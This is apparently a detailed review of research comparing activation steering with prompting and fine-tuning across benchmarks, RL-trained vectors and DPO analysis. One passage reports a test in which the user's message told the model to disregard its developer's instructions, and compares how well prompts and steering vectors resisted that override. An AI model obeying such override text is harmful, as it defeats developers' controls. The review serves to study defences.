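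Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning and then the other methods. ReFT-r1 was the only steering method that came near the fine-tuned models. It learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering toward it, and at test time it adds that direction to the activations as a fixed vector. Full fine-tuning took a lot of compute, so its score covers only 20 concepts.

Prompting's lead over fine-tuning comes mostly from the larger model. On the 2B model, prompting and LoReFT both averaged 0.71. On the 9B model, prompting rose to 1.07 and LoReFT only to 0.77, while LoRA fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A larger model follows requests better, but fine-tuning it on 72 answers written by GPT-4o-mini apparently helps little. LoRA's score on AxBench is therefore a low standard, and a steering method that beats it isn't necessarily as good as fine-tuning in general.

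The methods ranked very differently on detection. The difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically tied for first place, and prompting a model to judge the passage scored slightly lower. However, a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so much of this task can be done without using the model's activations.

When Wu and colleagues chose SAE features by their automatic labels, the features detected concepts poorly, scoring 0.695. They then used the labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

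### Training the same kind of vector better

Oddly, the trained vector came last, even though it has the same form as the difference in means and Wu and colleagues trained it much as they trained LoRA. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), a team with many of the same members, made such vectors far more effective by changing how they trained them.

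Their first change was to multiply the vector by a random strength at every training step. This presumably helps because the test also uses the vector at many strengths. With this change, the ordinary supervised loss and a hyperparameter search, a single vector averaged 0.65 across the four AxBench settings, up from 0.026.

The second change was a new loss, called Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). It uses pairs of answers to the same instruction x: an answer y_c that contains the concept and an ordinary answer y. With the vector added, training increases

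Δ = (β / |y_c|) log p(y_c | x) − (1 / |y|) log p(y | x)

where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds y_c much less likely than y. A second term in the loss covers the opposite case. It projects the vector out of any activation that points along it, and then rewards the model for preferring the ordinary answer. One training run thus produces a vector that can both introduce and suppress a concept.

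An earlier method for training vectors, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), kept DPO's comparison with the original model's probabilities and averaged only 0.19 on the same four settings. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this comparison limits the vector, because the original model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. They also cite Turner and colleagues (2025), who worked with Google's Gemini models, as evidence that BiPO is less effective on production-size models.

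RePS raised the vector's average from 0.65 to 0.72. Most of the improvement over AxBench's trained vector therefore comes from the better training procedure, and the preference loss adds less. Prompting still scored higher, at 0.894.

The comparison with LoRA depends on the size of the model. With RePS, LoRA beat the vector on Gemma-2-2B, at 0.80 to 0.68 on average. On Gemma-2-9B the vector won by 0.76 to 0.63. Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested two larger models on 100 concepts, with longer answers:

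| Method, trained with RePS | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (no training) | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT | 0.651 | 0.436 |

Of the trained methods, the one with the fewest trainable parameters did best, which is surprising because LoRA and LoReFT can make richer changes and acted on four layers. One possible reason is that a flexible method can more easily learn the wrong thing from a small dataset. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that a wider search over settings might also improve the results of LoRA and LoReFT. For now, the result supports using a vector when examples are few, but it is weaker evidence about which method would do best with plenty of data.

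Vectors had a clearer advantage over prompts when a user tried to undo the intervention. The developer tried to keep 20 kinds of content or formatting out of the answers, and the user's message told the model to disregard its instructions. On Gemma-3-27B, a developer's prompt scored 0.275 out of 2 for suppression when placed before the user's message and 0.135 when placed after it, while the RePS vector scored 0.734. Without an attack, prompting suppressed concepts better than the vector on the same model, scoring 1.258 to the vector's 1.031. The attack worked better on larger models, which are better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

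### Choosing better SAE features

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend SAEs by arguing that AxBench tested them with bad labels. If a feature's label is wrong, steering with that feature will not produce the labelled concept, even if the feature has a strong and consistent effect of its own.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with human ones: the tags, such as "baseball", that users attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They ran posts from 11 forums through Gemma-2-9B and recorded how often each SAE feature was active in each post. They matched features to the tags those features predicted best, dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, and removed features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

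For several forums, the selected features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA and far better than the SAE features in the original test. The selected features still did worse than prompting, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Prompting also improved, possibly because forum tags are simpler concepts than many of the automatic labels.

These gains come from selecting features, since the SAEs already existed and nobody trained new steering vectors. But Jørgensen and Hansen tested their features on forum tags and compared the results with a LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had measured on other concepts, at other layers. They also chose each feature's steering strength from 20 answers, compared with five in AxBench. The experiment shows that AxBench underrated SAE features whose labels are accurate. Because the procedure discards tags that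 have no good match, it doesn't show that a developer with a particular concept in mind will find a feature for it.

Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with features for products either. They describe it as controlled damage to the model, and think it is mainly useful for checking what a feature does.

### Imitating what a prompt does

Since prompting works so well, steering could try to copy its effect on the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured that effect by running the same answer through a model twice, once with a steering prompt before it and once without, and subtracting the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas a fixed vector shifts every token's activations by the same amount.

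Their replacement for the prompt keeps one direction z per layer but lets its strength depend on the activation:

h ← h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · z

The vector w and the number b form a small probe that determines how much of z each token receives, and α sets the overall strength. Heyman and Vandeputte trained z, w and b to make the steered activations match those the prompt produced, and left α for the user to choose. Their best version, Prompt Steering Replacement, edits the activations at every layer.

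They also trained simpler versions, which show where the improvement comes from. On Gemma-2-9B, a fixed vector at one layer scored 0.633 when trained to make the desired answers probable and 0.903 when trained to match the prompt's activations. Letting the strength vary between tokens at a single layer made almost no difference (0.900). Fixed vectors at every layer scored 1.053, close to the 1.075 from prompting, and letting their strengths vary between tokens raised the score to 1.120. Most of the gain on this model therefore came from the training target and the extra layers.

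On Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, matching the prompt's activations with a fixed vector at one layer lowered the score from 0.504 to 0.311. The full method still scored highest, at 0.871 compared with 0.731 for prompting. Its advantage came from expressing the concept more strongly, though its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

The same method roughly matched or beat prompting on personality traits. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination, adjusting the strength until the answers were as coherent as prompted ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, the full method produced trait scores of 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9, compared with 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompting. Steering with a difference in means at one layer produced scores of only 28.9, 30.2 and 34.8.

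Formatting instructions were harder. Some include details, such as how many sections an answer should have, that one direction with one strength can't specify. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of these instructions when the prompt stated them, and at most 71.9% with steering alone. Combining prompting with a trained single-layer edit worked best, raising the rate to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B and from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral-7B, though Mistral's coherence score fell by six points. Developers who can write a prompt may therefore get more from adding steering to it than from using steering instead.

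### One steering module for many concepts

All the vectors so far need training or selection for each new concept. Flow-based Activation Steering (FLAS), from Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, instead takes a description of the concept in words. A separate neural network v reads the description c and the current activation h, and moves the activation in three small steps:

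h ← h + (T/3) · v(h, t, c)

Here t is the network's input for the current position along the path, and T is the total distance, which works much like a steering strength. A fixed vector is the special case in which v does not depend on h or t. Jin, Deng and colleagues kept the language model frozen and trained only the steering network, on a larger AxBench collection of about 16,000 concepts.

Jin and colleagues then tested their method on concepts not used in training. On Gemma-2-2B it scored 1.015 (95% confidence interval 0.968 to 1.060), clearly higher than prompting at 0.762. On Gemma-2-9B it scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091, a gap that is small compared with the uncertainty on the 2B model. They used T = 2 for every concept, so their method, unlike those in AxBench, did not benefit from picking the best strength for each concept.

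FLAS needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to outscore prompting on the 2B model, and its score was still rising at 16,000. Using one step instead of three lowered its score to 0.837, which was still higher than prompting's.

FLAS leaves the language model's weights unchanged but trains a separate steering network, with 97.6 million weights for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B model. A steering vector has only a few thousand numbers. In training effort and complexity, FLAS is closer to training an extra part of the model, which then serves many concepts.

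The table compares the replies. For methods that edit a single layer, it uses layer 20 of each model. It omits the SAE results because they used different concepts and layers.

| Method | Edit | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA in AxBench | Weight change | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Difference in means | One fixed vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| RePS | One fixed vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
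| Fixed vectors trained to match a prompt | One vector per layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Prompt Steering Replacement | Varying strength, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS, concepts seen in training | Separate network | 1.025 | 1.185 |

AxBench's original conclusion that prompting beats steering still holds for the low-compute method of adding the difference between average activations, but not for steering as a whole. The steering methods that match or beat prompting all rely on gradient descent, and they use either many layers or a large network. All of these scores come from a test of adding a topic to an answer, which is a different task from making a model more honest or less biased.

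### Painless Activation Steering

Cui and Chen used tasks closer to alignment to test vectors that take little compute to extract. They covered 18 datasets: ten on social bias, three on moral judgement, two on what they call alignment (sycophancy and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions), and three on knowledge and reasoning. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, a version of Mistral-7B called Nous-Hermes-2, and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They repeated every experiment 15 times.

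Painless Activation Steering builds its contrasts from a model's own answers to a labelled dataset. If a model outputs "London" when asked for the capital of France, one variant records the activations for the question followed by "Paris" and for the question followed by "London", then averages the difference over all the questions the model got wrong. Another variant records the activations for each whole question, including all its answer options, and subtracts the average for questions the model got wrong from the average for questions it got right. The method then uses a validation set to choose the layer and the strength.

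The headline gains in accuracy, averaged over the three models, were 10.1 percentage points on bias, 5.2 on morality and 34.8 on alignment. The wrong-answer variant produced the bias gain. According to the abstract, the alignment gain also came from vectors built from a model's mistakes, but the figure matches the detailed results for the variant that uses whole questions. By the same calculation, the wrong-answer variant gained about 25 points on alignment.

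The sycophancy results in the alignment figure are also inconsistent if the starting accuracies and gains refer to the same questions. Cui and Chen report that Nous-Hermes-2 started at 54% accuracy and gained 51 points, which would take it to 105%, and the sums for the other two models also exceed 100%. The TruthfulQA gains, which ranged from 21 to 33 points for the whole-question variant, don't have this problem, so a large improvement on that test is plausible even if the combined figure is too high.

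Knowledge and reasoning barely improved in two of the three models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, scores for Llama and Nous-Hermes-2 stayed level or fell by up to one point. The DeepSeek model gained four to seven points, but it had started at 62%, well below the others.

Cui and Chen compared steering directly with supervised fine-tuning, but only on TruthfulQA. They used Vicuna-7B, an openly available chat model, and a published copy that others had fine-tuned on TruthfulQA. Fine-tuning alone improved accuracy by 9%, while steering the original Vicuna improved it by 22%. Steering the fine-tuned copy gave a gain of 27%, and its final accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the steered original.

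Cui and Chen conclude that fine-tuning adds nothing once steering is in place. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one public fine-tuned copy of one model, which may not have been a good example of fine-tuning. The test would have been stronger if they had tuned the training settings as carefully as they tuned the layer and strength of their steering vectors.

The format of the tests also favours steering. Most of the tasks were multiple choice, and the vectors came from activations on questions in the same format. Cui and Chen removed the answer options from the ten bias tasks and had GPT-4o grade the free-form answers. Steering still helped on all ten, but accuracy was lower than with the options.

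Steering combined well with prompting here too. Ten worked examples in the prompt, taken from a model's earlier mistakes, worked about as well as the vectors. Adding the vectors raised accuracy by a further 3.2 points on bias, 4.3 on morality and 16.7 on alignment.

The vectors that produced the largest gains also caused the largest losses on other tasks. Most vectors changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by only a few points, but the sycophancy vectors lowered it by 21 points on average and the TruthfulQA vectors by 13. In the worst case, Llama lost 38 points. Cui and Chen attribute these losses to the strengths their validation step selected, which went up to 32 for sycophancy and 8 for TruthfulQA. With the strength capped at 5, the average loss was 9%. They advise keeping the strength near 1 and switching the vector off for other tasks. The main gains came from uncapped strengths,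 however, so a developer who follows this advice should expect smaller gains.

### Reasoning without the content

Steering can come close to supervised fine-tuning on a reasoning task if the model already has the skill and a bias gets in the way. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example. The models had to judge whether an argument was logically valid, regardless of whether its content was believable. Language models tend to confuse the two, as people do. The scores below are accuracies with a penalty for this bias:

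| Model and language | Steering | Supervised fine-tuning | Step-by-step prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, English | 95.0 | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, high-resource languages | 85.4 | 84.6 | 57.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, low-resource languages | 65.3 | 70.1 | 55.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, English | 98.3 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, high-resource languages | 89.7 | 93.4 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, low-resource languages | 76.6 | 77.0 | 53.6 |

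Fine-tuning beat steering in five of the six rows, by 0.4 to 4.8 points. Both did far better than asking the model to reason step by step, the reverse of the order in AxBench. It is easy to prompt a model to mention baseball, but telling it to think carefully did not stop it from judging an argument by its conclusion.

The steering that produced this improvement also sharply reduced performance on factual tasks, because it suppresses the meaning of the text, which factual questions depend on. Formal logic tasks were often less affected. Such steering makes sense for checking arguments but would be harmful if left on all the time.

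### How much data and computation each method needs

Extracted vectors are most useful when data are scarce. When Cui and Chen increased the number of training questions from 12 to 2,400, accuracy improved only moderately. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compares steering with LoRA on TruthfulQA, using Llama-3.1-8B and the same number of examples for each method. Its steering method edits queries, the vectors attention heads use to compute their matching scores. Steering beat LoRA at every dataset size and left the model's scores on four general benchmarks almost unchanged, while LoRA's general scores fell steadily as the number of examples grew. This suggests that LoRA was overfitting to a narrow dataset, which more varied training data or gentler settings might prevent.

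Equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal information, because the methods learn from different kinds of data. A difference in means needs only labelled texts, whereas LoRA needs complete answers to imitate. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares them on 11 tasks with very little supervision. Its steering methods, one of which varies the strength with the context, extract their vectors from one dataset and tune their strengths on another. LoRA and ReFT train only on the second, because the first has labels but no answers. A result in favour of steering would therefore partly reflect the extra labelled data. The steering methods and ReFT also edit the residual stream after every block, while LoRA changes only the MLP matrix that writes to it. Each task has only 50 test prompts, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage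 points.

Data for a single concept can cost less than one cent. In AxBench, each of the 144 synthetic examples for a concept cost less than $0.00006. Computing the vector is also fast. Cui and Chen contrast their runs of under two minutes with the hours or days that reinforcement learning takes.

This saving is smaller for the better methods. Wu, Yu and colleagues ran 72 training configurations for each combination of loss and method on the smaller models, and 168 on the larger ones. Prompt Steering Replacement needs a prompt that already works, because it learns from examples where prompting succeeded. It makes most sense when a developer wants to keep a prompt's effect without keeping the prompt in the text. SAE features need no training for each concept, but someone must first train the SAE, and matching features to the tags of one forum can take up to a day on a server with H100 processors.

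How much computation each method adds when the model runs depends on how many behaviours a developer needs. One LoRA adapter can be merged into the weights, after which it adds none. Steering vectors are easier to swap than adapters, which matters when a service offers many behaviours. Wu, Yu and colleagues point out that merging is impractical for such a service, and that swapping adapters between requests slows the model down.

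Ostermann and colleagues propose judging fine-tuning, prompting and steering on eight functional criteria, which can show differences that a single score would hide. In their account, steering stands out because it acts locally and reversibly without changing any parameters. Reversibility is an advantage over full fine-tuning, which is hard to undo without a copy of the old weights. It is less of an advantage over an unmerged LoRA adapter, which a developer can also remove, and no advantage over a prompt.

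## Training only steering vectors with reinforcement learning

The best steering vectors in the head-to-head tests were trained on written examples. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score what the model writes, not examples. Developers use it to train models to reason through mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. This training usually adjusts all the weights or a LoRA. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained only steering vectors instead, in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*.

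They froze every weight and added one trainable vector to the residual stream at the end of each layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of width 4,096, so training adjusts 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, equal to about 0.0016% of the model's 8 billion weights. The vectors act at every token, so they work like biases, which explains the paper's title.

The model writes several solutions to each problem. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it ends with the correct answer in a box, and 0 otherwise. Training then compares each solution's reward r with the average reward b for the same problem:

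advantage = r − b

If one of four solutions is correct, b is 0.25, so the correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Gradient descent makes solutions with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. Full training used the same reward but could change every weight.

### Scores on mathematics

Sinii and colleagues trained seven models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems, most of them from competitions. The table shows the average percentage correct:

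| Model | Untrained | Vectors only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

On six of the seven models, the vectors came within a point of full training or beat it. On the seventh, Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered about 70% of the gain.

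In the first row, the smallest Qwen model solved under 1% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set, before training and 57.5% with a trained vector at each layer. The untrained model could probably already do much of the work but failed to finish or to present its answer in the form the checker accepts, since training so few numbers is unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics. These gains may therefore overstate how much mathematics the models learned.

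### What the vectors do

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained one vector at a time, each at a different layer, to see how such vectors work. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 40% with the best single vectors, compared with 42.9% with vectors at every layer and 43.8% with full training.

The vector at the last layer is the easiest to understand because no later layer processes it. It affects token scores only directly, shifting a given token's score by roughly the same amount at every position. Raising a token's score by c multiplies its odds by e^c. With c = 2, a probability of 10% rises to about 45%, and a probability of 0.001% rises to about 0.007%. A constant boost therefore matters mainly where the token was already fairly likely.

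In Qwen, the vector mostly boosted "To" as the first word of the solution. Sinii and colleagues then put "To" at the end of each prompt and ran the model without any vector. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding token was "Step", and the effect was smaller. When Llama always output its most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector keeps acting after the first word, when it is no longer useful.

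A vector at the second-to-last layer still passes through one block, so it could work by changing where that block's attention heads look. Mostly it doesn't. In Qwen, adding the vector after the attention step preserved more than half of its gain. Feeding it only into the content that one particular head copies between tokens, without changing that head's attention weights, recovered the rest. A head with attention weights a_j computes a weighted sum of the inputs x_j, multiplied by a learned matrix W. Adding s to every input gives

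Σ a_j (x_j + s)W = Σ a_j x_j W + sW

because the attention weights sum to one. The extra term sW is the same wherever the head looks, so this route is equivalent to adding another fixed vector just before the MLP. The second-to-last vector thus works through the MLP and through its direct effect on token scores. It favours words such as "calculations" over "solution", along with line breaks and the symbols that open comments in code. In Llama, about 70% of the gain survived when the vector skipped attention, but no single head accounted for the remainder.

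Vectors trained at many layers gave similar scores, but early vectors do not seem to turn into later ones as they move through the model. Sinii and colleagues measured the shift that each early vector caused at later layers and found it nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there. They also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and both did worse. Gradient descent could search every remaining direction, so the original direction seems to matter at those layers.

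The vectors partly transfer between models of the same family and size. On a scale where 0 is the recipient model's performance without vectors and 1 is its performance with its own, vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.94 in the instruction-tuned version. Most of the 14 pairings scored much lower, typically around a third, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruction-tuned 7B model worse (−0.34). Extracted vectors can also transfer poorly. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* reports that a direction controlling cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason.

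### Training without correct answers

The reward need not come from an answer key. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, had models write 32 to 64 solutions to each problem and treated the most common answer as correct. Solutions that agreed with the majority earned +1 and the rest −1. Training adjusted 100,352 numbers, one vector for each of 28 layers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, the same set of 500 problems, which served for both training and testing:

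| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, one answer | 45.9 | 56.0 |
| No training, majority vote over many answers | 73.4 | 65.5 |
| Vectors, majority-vote reward | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| LoRA of equal size, majority-vote reward | 69.3 | 78.8 |
| Full training, majority-vote reward | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| Vectors, correct answers | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| Full training, correct answers | 87.9 | 85.1 |

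The vectors also raised the two models' scores on 4,500 other problems from the same source, from 46.3% to 70.9% and from 52.5% to 75.4%, so the gains did not come just from memorising the 500 problems.

Full training with correct answers beat the vectors by 12 points on Qwen2.5-7B, the largest gap in any of these mathematics experiments. Full training may have learned something the vectors can't express, or it may have memorised some answers, since the training problems were also the test problems. Running both on the 4,500 other problems would help separate the two explanations.

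A majority vote is only a good teacher when the model's most common answer is right. Suppose the correct answer's probability exceeds that of its nearest rival by Δ. With G solutions and K possible answers, Vakada and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong majority is at most

(K − 1) · exp(−GΔ² / 2)

For five possible answers, 64 solutions and a margin of 0.4, the bound is 2.4%. But if the most common answer is wrong, collecting more solutions only makes the reward more reliably wrong. In a test with images, the trained model answered "0" to all 49 questions about the age gap between people.

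Which parameters are trained matters, as well as how many. Vakada and colleagues calculated the gradient for the whole model and measured the share of its squared length that came from the parameters they allowed to change. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and only the first parameter can change, the share is 9/25. They compared vectors with the same number of parameters, each trained alone at one of nine layers. Training at layers with a larger share usually led to higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.917.

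### Image and video models

In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) tested a constant shift on diffusion transformers, which turn random noise into an image or video over many steps, predicting at each step how the picture should change. A constant shift seems even less suited to generating images, because the words to draw and the objects to arrange change with every prompt.

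Meral and colleagues took eight public models that others had improved with reinforcement learning, for goals such as drawing legible text, arranging objects correctly and matching human preferences. For each one, they froze the original model and fitted steering vectors to make its predictions match those of the improved model, without using the reward. The vectors could differ between layers and between early and late steps, but were the same for every prompt, token and random seed.

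The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in reward on the six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on two video models. The video evidence is more limited because the other four public video models that Meral and colleagues evaluated showed no clear gain to recover.

They also fitted a LoRA with the same number of parameters, which can shift each input differently. They detected no difference between it and the vectors on seven of the eight models. On the eighth, a video model, the LoRA recovered 69.7% of the gain, while the vectors recovered 111.9%. When they instead trained the vectors from zero with reinforcement learning, the vectors reached 104.6% of the original gain on text and 103.6% on human preference. People who compared the resulting images with those from the fully trained models rated them about equal.

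How does one shift help with so many different prompts? In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, most of its effect passes through the attention that image tokens pay to the prompt. In a simplified case where a vector δ moves all the text tokens' keys (the vectors that attention compares with the image token's query q), the odds of attending to text rather than image get multiplied by

exp(q·δ / √d_h)

where d_h is the width of the attention head. The shift δ is constant, but q depends on the image and the prompt, so the result does too. When Meral and colleagues made image tokens read the unsteered version of the text, the vectors kept only 20.5% of their gain on drawing text. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept 26.4% of its own, so its gain seems to follow much the same route.

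The vectors were worse at reproducing the effect of supervised fine-tuning that taught a model to draw a new person. For six fictional people, they recovered 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness, less than a LoRA of the same size did.

### Does reinforcement learning only elicit existing abilities?

Both research groups take their results as evidence that reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a model can already do. A fixed vector contains no information about the problem at hand, so anything specific to that problem must come from the frozen weights. If training only the vector works as well as full training, then full training presumably didn't need to add new problem-specific computation either.

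Several details fit this view. The word "To" raised Qwen's score by 10 points without teaching it any mathematics. Part of the measured gain also comes from making the model less random. The trained models in these tests sampled their answers, and Sinii and colleagues found that untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 11.7% when sampling but 21.5% when it always chose the most probable token. Full training raised the sampling score to 26.4%, so changing the decoding setting alone gives about two thirds of that gain. Similarly, on prompts where the original image model failed three times out of three, it still succeeded 14.9% of the time on a fourth attempt, so it had the ability but was unreliable. The vectors recovered nearly all of the improvement on these prompts.

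The training algorithm also favors abilities the model already has. If every solution the model generates for a problem is wrong, they all have the same reward and an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Training has to start from problems the model sometimes solves. Over a long run, it could still build new abilities, as progress on easier problems lets the model start solving harder ones.

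I don't think that matching full training with a steering vector proves the model already had the ability. One problem is that what counts as already having an ability is partly a matter of definition. For example, suppose an MLP unit outputs max(0, x − 1), where x always lies between 0 and 1, so it outputs zero on every normal input. If a steering vector adds 1 to x, the unit outputs the original value of x. The vector adds no new weights, but the model now computes something it never computed before.

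The fictional people pose a more concrete difficulty, because the original model could not draw them, yet fixed vectors recovered most of the improvement in likeness. Those vectors must hold some information about particular faces. Perhaps they only combine facial features the model already knew, but much learning also consists of combining what is already known.

The full training runs were also modest, which makes them easier to match. Qwen2.5-7B reached 77.3% on MATH500 with full training and 74.7% with steering vectors alone. Sinii and colleagues list scores of up to 82.2% from other groups' reinforcement learning on the same model, and 88.1% for a version trained on a stronger model's solutions. Nobody has shown that training one vector per layer can match those scores. Vakada and colleagues stopped every run after 200 steps. All the language models had at most about 15 billion parameters,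 and the main evidence comes from mathematics, on which the Qwen models do unusually well.

The experiments support only the conclusion that, in most of these runs, the gain did not require new input-dependent changes. Such changes may not help with these rewards, or current algorithms may fail to learn them; Meral and colleagues leave the question open. Drawing out an existing ability would be enough for many alignment goals, since a model that answers dishonestly could often have answered honestly, but the language-model experiments rewarded final answers and did not test honesty or refusal. Only the image and video experiments used human-preference rewards, the rewards closest to those in RLHF.

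### What the training still costs

A set of steering vectors is tiny, but training it requires most of the same steps as ordinary reinforcement learning. In the single-layer experiments, each training step used 128 problems with 16 solutions apiece, or 2,048 full solutions, which the model had to generate token by token. Training a vector at the first layer also requires passing the gradient back through every frozen layer above it.

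For Qwen2.5-14B, training only steering vectors reduced the memory that the optimiser needs for its running statistics from 13.8 gigabytes to 240 kilobytes. Over 314 steps, copying the updated parameters to the system that writes the solutions took 34 seconds, down from 52 minutes. Vakada and colleagues found that total computation fell from about 80 GPU-hours for full training to just under 5 for vectors. Extracting a vector instead of training one takes much less computation still.

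### Why extracted vectors did worse

Cui and Chen's extracted vectors helped little with reasoning in two of their three models. This is consistent with the gains from training, because a useful vector can exist even when averaging doesn't produce it.

The image experiments give the clearest comparison. Meral and colleagues also computed the average difference between the activations of the original and improved models, and added that to the original. These averaged vectors had the same form as the fitted ones and acted at the same places:

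| Reward (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium) | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | 61.0% of the gain | 90.8% |
| Legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Correct arrangement of objects | 12.2% | 95.9% |

For human preference, the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short, and lengthening them closed much of the gap. For legible text, they pointed in the wrong direction. When Meral and colleagues removed the fitted vectors' component along the averaged ones, the remainder kept 96% of their gain.

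Training favors whatever changes the output, even if it is a small shift in the activations that later layers amplify, whereas an average gives the most weight to the largest shifts. Cui and Chen's task was also harder because they had no improved model to compare against and had to rely on the difference between right and wrong answers. Much of that difference is specific to each question and cancels in the average, and what remains may not help a model reason. The number of layers probably matters less, since single trained vectors in Qwen2.5-Math-7B achieved most of the improvement from full training.

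## What fine-tuning does to activations, and how activation directions assist training

Researchers can study what fine-tuning did to a language model by subtracting its activations before training from those after, as Meral and colleagues did with image models. Developers can also use activation directions in training to find bad data, block a side effect or supply a reward.

### DPO at the last layer

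In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO amounts to learning a steering vector. Their derivation starts with a single next token. Let w be the preferred token and l the rejected one, with unembedding vectors u_w and u_l. Each token's log-probability is its score minus a normalising term that is the same for every token, so the term cancels:

log p(w) − log p(l) = h·u_w − h·u_l = h·(u_w − u_l)

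Suppose u_w = (1, 0), u_l = (0, 1) and the final activation h is (1, 1). The gap is zero, so the two tokens are equally probable. Adding half of u_w − u_l to h gives (1.5, 0.5). The gap is now 1, so the preferred token is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one.

Write v for u_w − u_l. For one token, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β(h·v − Δ))

where Δ is the same gap in the original model, β is a setting, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to h is −β(1 − σ(β(h·v − Δ)))v. Everything in front of v is a single number, so the push on h always lies along v, and it weakens as the model learns the preference.

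The derivation shows much less about whole answers. The vector v is different for every pair of tokens, so a common direction appears only if these vectors cluster, as Raina and colleagues acknowledge. After the first token where two answers differ, the model computes the remaining tokens from different contexts, so the normalising terms no longer cancel. Gradient descent also changes weights rather than h itself, and a weight change generally shifts h differently for each input.

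The case for a single vector therefore rests on measurement. Raina and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two public preference datasets and compared its final-layer activations with the original model's on held-out prompts. They then computed the cosine similarity between each prompt's shift and the average shift, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The shifts were very similar across prompts. Most values fell between 0.92 and 0.96, and the second-largest independent component of the shifts was typically less than a tenth the size of the largest.

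Raina and colleagues then ran two tests, using a different vector in each, although they call both v\*. Adding a token-difference vector to the original model's final activations improved its alignment ratings and lowered its toxicity up to a moderate strength, beyond which the answers drifted away from the request. Subtracting the averaged shift from the DPO model lowered every alignment measure, and at strength 1 the model behaved almost like the original. The two vectors need not be equal, since the first is a difference between two unembedding vectors and the second is an average of measured shifts.

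The subtraction result follows almost directly from the cosines. If a shift has a cosine of 0.94 with the average, removing its component along the average leaves 1 − 0.94² ≈ 12% of its squared length. The final activation is then close to the original model's. The token probabilities are also close, because training left the unembedding vectors fixed.

Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches models how to behave and not what to believe. I don't think the evidence supports this, because any change in what a model writes must change its final activations, whatever caused it. If one model became better at recognising harmful requests in its middle layers and another only added a refusal vector at the end, their final activations on a set of harmful prompts could shift in exactly the same way.

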